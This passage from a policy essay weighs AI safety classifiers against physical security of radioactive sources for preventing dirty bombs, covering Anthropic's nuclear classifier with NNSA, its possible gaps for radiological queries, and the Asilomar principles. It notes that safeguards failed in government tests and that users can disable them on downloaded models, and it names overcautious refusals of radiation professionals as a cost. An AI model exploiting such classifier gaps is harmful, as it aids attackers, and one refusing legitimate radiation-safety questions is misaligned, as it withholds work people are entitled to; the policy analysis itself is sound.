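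It is also unclear whether the classifier covers dirty bombs. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a trade newsletter, reported that the work was meant to withhold information useful for a radiological dispersal device as well. But Anthropic's description refers only to nuclear weapons, and its test results are for "nuclear weapons queries". A classifier that recognises those very well could still be poor at recognising a plan to spread radioactive material. Dirty bomb queries may also be harder to classify, since hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day and their staff have many legitimate questions about them.

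Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. Khlaaf, whose background is in nuclear safety, calls the classifier "security theater" because a model that was not trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. This criticism assumes that an attacker needs secrets. It is fairly strong for nuclear weapons, though a model might still help someone by explaining and combining public facts. It is much weaker for dirty bombs, because most of the relevant science is public and a model can learn it from ordinary textbooks.

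### Developers and governments each lack half the evidence

Anthropic says the hardest part of the project was getting a security agency and a private company to work together. NNSA had to protect classified information, and the company had to protect its users' data. The shared list and artificial prompts got around both restrictions and let the two sides agree on what a dangerous conversation looks like, but they did not establish how often such conversations occur.

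Developers can't properly judge an answer about nuclear weapons without knowing what is secret, which is why OpenAI thinks the subject can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. Outside experts can judge radiological plans, as they did in Amazon's trial, but governments know more about who is trying to build a dirty bomb, how earlier plots failed and which sites are poorly protected. Publishing those details could help an attacker, but if they stay secret, developers have to guess how many attackers lack know-how, and the value of their safeguards depends on that number.

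Developers see conversations and new abilities before any government does. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may be the first to notice a dangerous capability, but that weapons experts have to judge whether it creates a concrete risk. They also think the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable models. They want a standing forum where companies and weapons experts decide together which capabilities need closer attention.

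Even when secret testing works well, outsiders can't check the results, and other developers can't learn from them unless somebody shares a version that is safe to release. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers. That spreads the safeguard, but it doesn't tell the public how much the models helped in NNSA's tests.

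Arrangements between one company and one agency are also fragile. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The dispute could affect the people best placed to improve the classifier, although it was unrelated to whether the classifier worked.

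### The Asilomar principles

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and research institutes at Asilomar in California. The organisers then adopted seven non-binding principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The participants did not sign the principles individually.

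Two of the seven bear on dirty bombs. The fourth calls on developers to assess new capabilities before release and to consider whether they lower practical barriers to using weapons. Those would include barriers to obtaining material, which most model tests ignore. The seventh calls for defences against AI-assisted attacks on nuclear and biological facilities, including attempts to steal material. It also calls for defences against convincing false information about such weapons, which matters particularly for dirty bombs because much of the harm they cause comes from fear.

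But Berke and colleagues refer only to nuclear and biological threats and never mention radioactive sources. A hospital with a strong source is not usually considered a nuclear or biological facility. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because William Potter, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2023 article on why the world should still worry about dirty bombs. It is probably because the meeting was held to discuss dangers to human survival, and dirty bombs again fall below that level of harm.

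### Guard the material or the model?

If the bottleneck argument is right, governments and companies should put most of their effort into protecting radioactive material. Locks and alarms work whether or not a thief uses AI. Model safeguards can fail, as they did in GAO's tests, and users can disable them on downloaded models. Better security also prevents ordinary thefts and accidents, so it is useful even if no terrorist ever tries to build a dirty bomb. It also doesn't restrict what people can ask AI. Radiation safety officers, hospital physicists and emergency planners all need to understand dirty bombs, and an overcautious model would refuse some of their questions.

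Safeguards on AI models have different advantages. A company can update its filters for all users worldwide within days, whereas replacing radioactive sources in hospitals takes years, and a government can do it only within its own borders. Amazon found a radiological problem and changed its model before wide release, while the NRC stopped nearly all work on GAO's recommendations after more than a decade of audits. Model safeguards can also apply to people whom locks don't stop, such as employees who already have access to a source.

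The burden of extending existing safeguards is probably modest, too. Developers already run classifiers for biological and chemical weapons, and adding another subject takes less work than starting from nothing. The main drawbacks are refusals of legitimate questions and time spent reviewing false alarms. A filter that reacts to signs of intent to harm people will cause far fewer of these problems than one that blocks every question about radiation.

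The two approaches also reduce risk more together than either does alone. If better security halves the chance that an attacker gets the material, and safeguards cut the chance of having the know-how by a fifth, the combined risk falls by 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). The reduction is smaller if the attackers who get material already have the know-how. The two approaches also tend to fail for different reasons, since getting past a classifier doesn't help an attacker break into a storage site, or vice versa.

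No single body has to choose between securing radioactive material and restricting chatbots, because AI developers can't post guards in hospitals and nuclear regulators can't retrain chatbots. The danger is that each uses the other's safeguards, which it neither controls nor checks, as an excuse to weaken its own. A developer may skip radiological tests on the grounds that the material is the real bottleneck, and a regulator may relax a licensing rule on the assumption that chatbots will refuse to help.

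Securing radioactive sources and improving AI filters are both worth funding, but not equally. Money spent on a poorly protected source probably improves safety more than the same amount spent on a slightly better filter, because the source is dangerous with or without AI. Among the steps developers could take, testing their models separately for radiological weapons risk has the strongest case. Such a test costs much less than the damage a mistaken assumption could cause, and a company needs the results to determine whether its model requires a radiological safeguard at all.

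The Asilomar principles also address incentives, which neither approach covers. Berke and colleagues want governments to pair limits on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce people's incentives to seek them. Basayev's group had already placed radioactive material in Moscow when it chose to go no further, and locks and filters don't influence that kind of choice.
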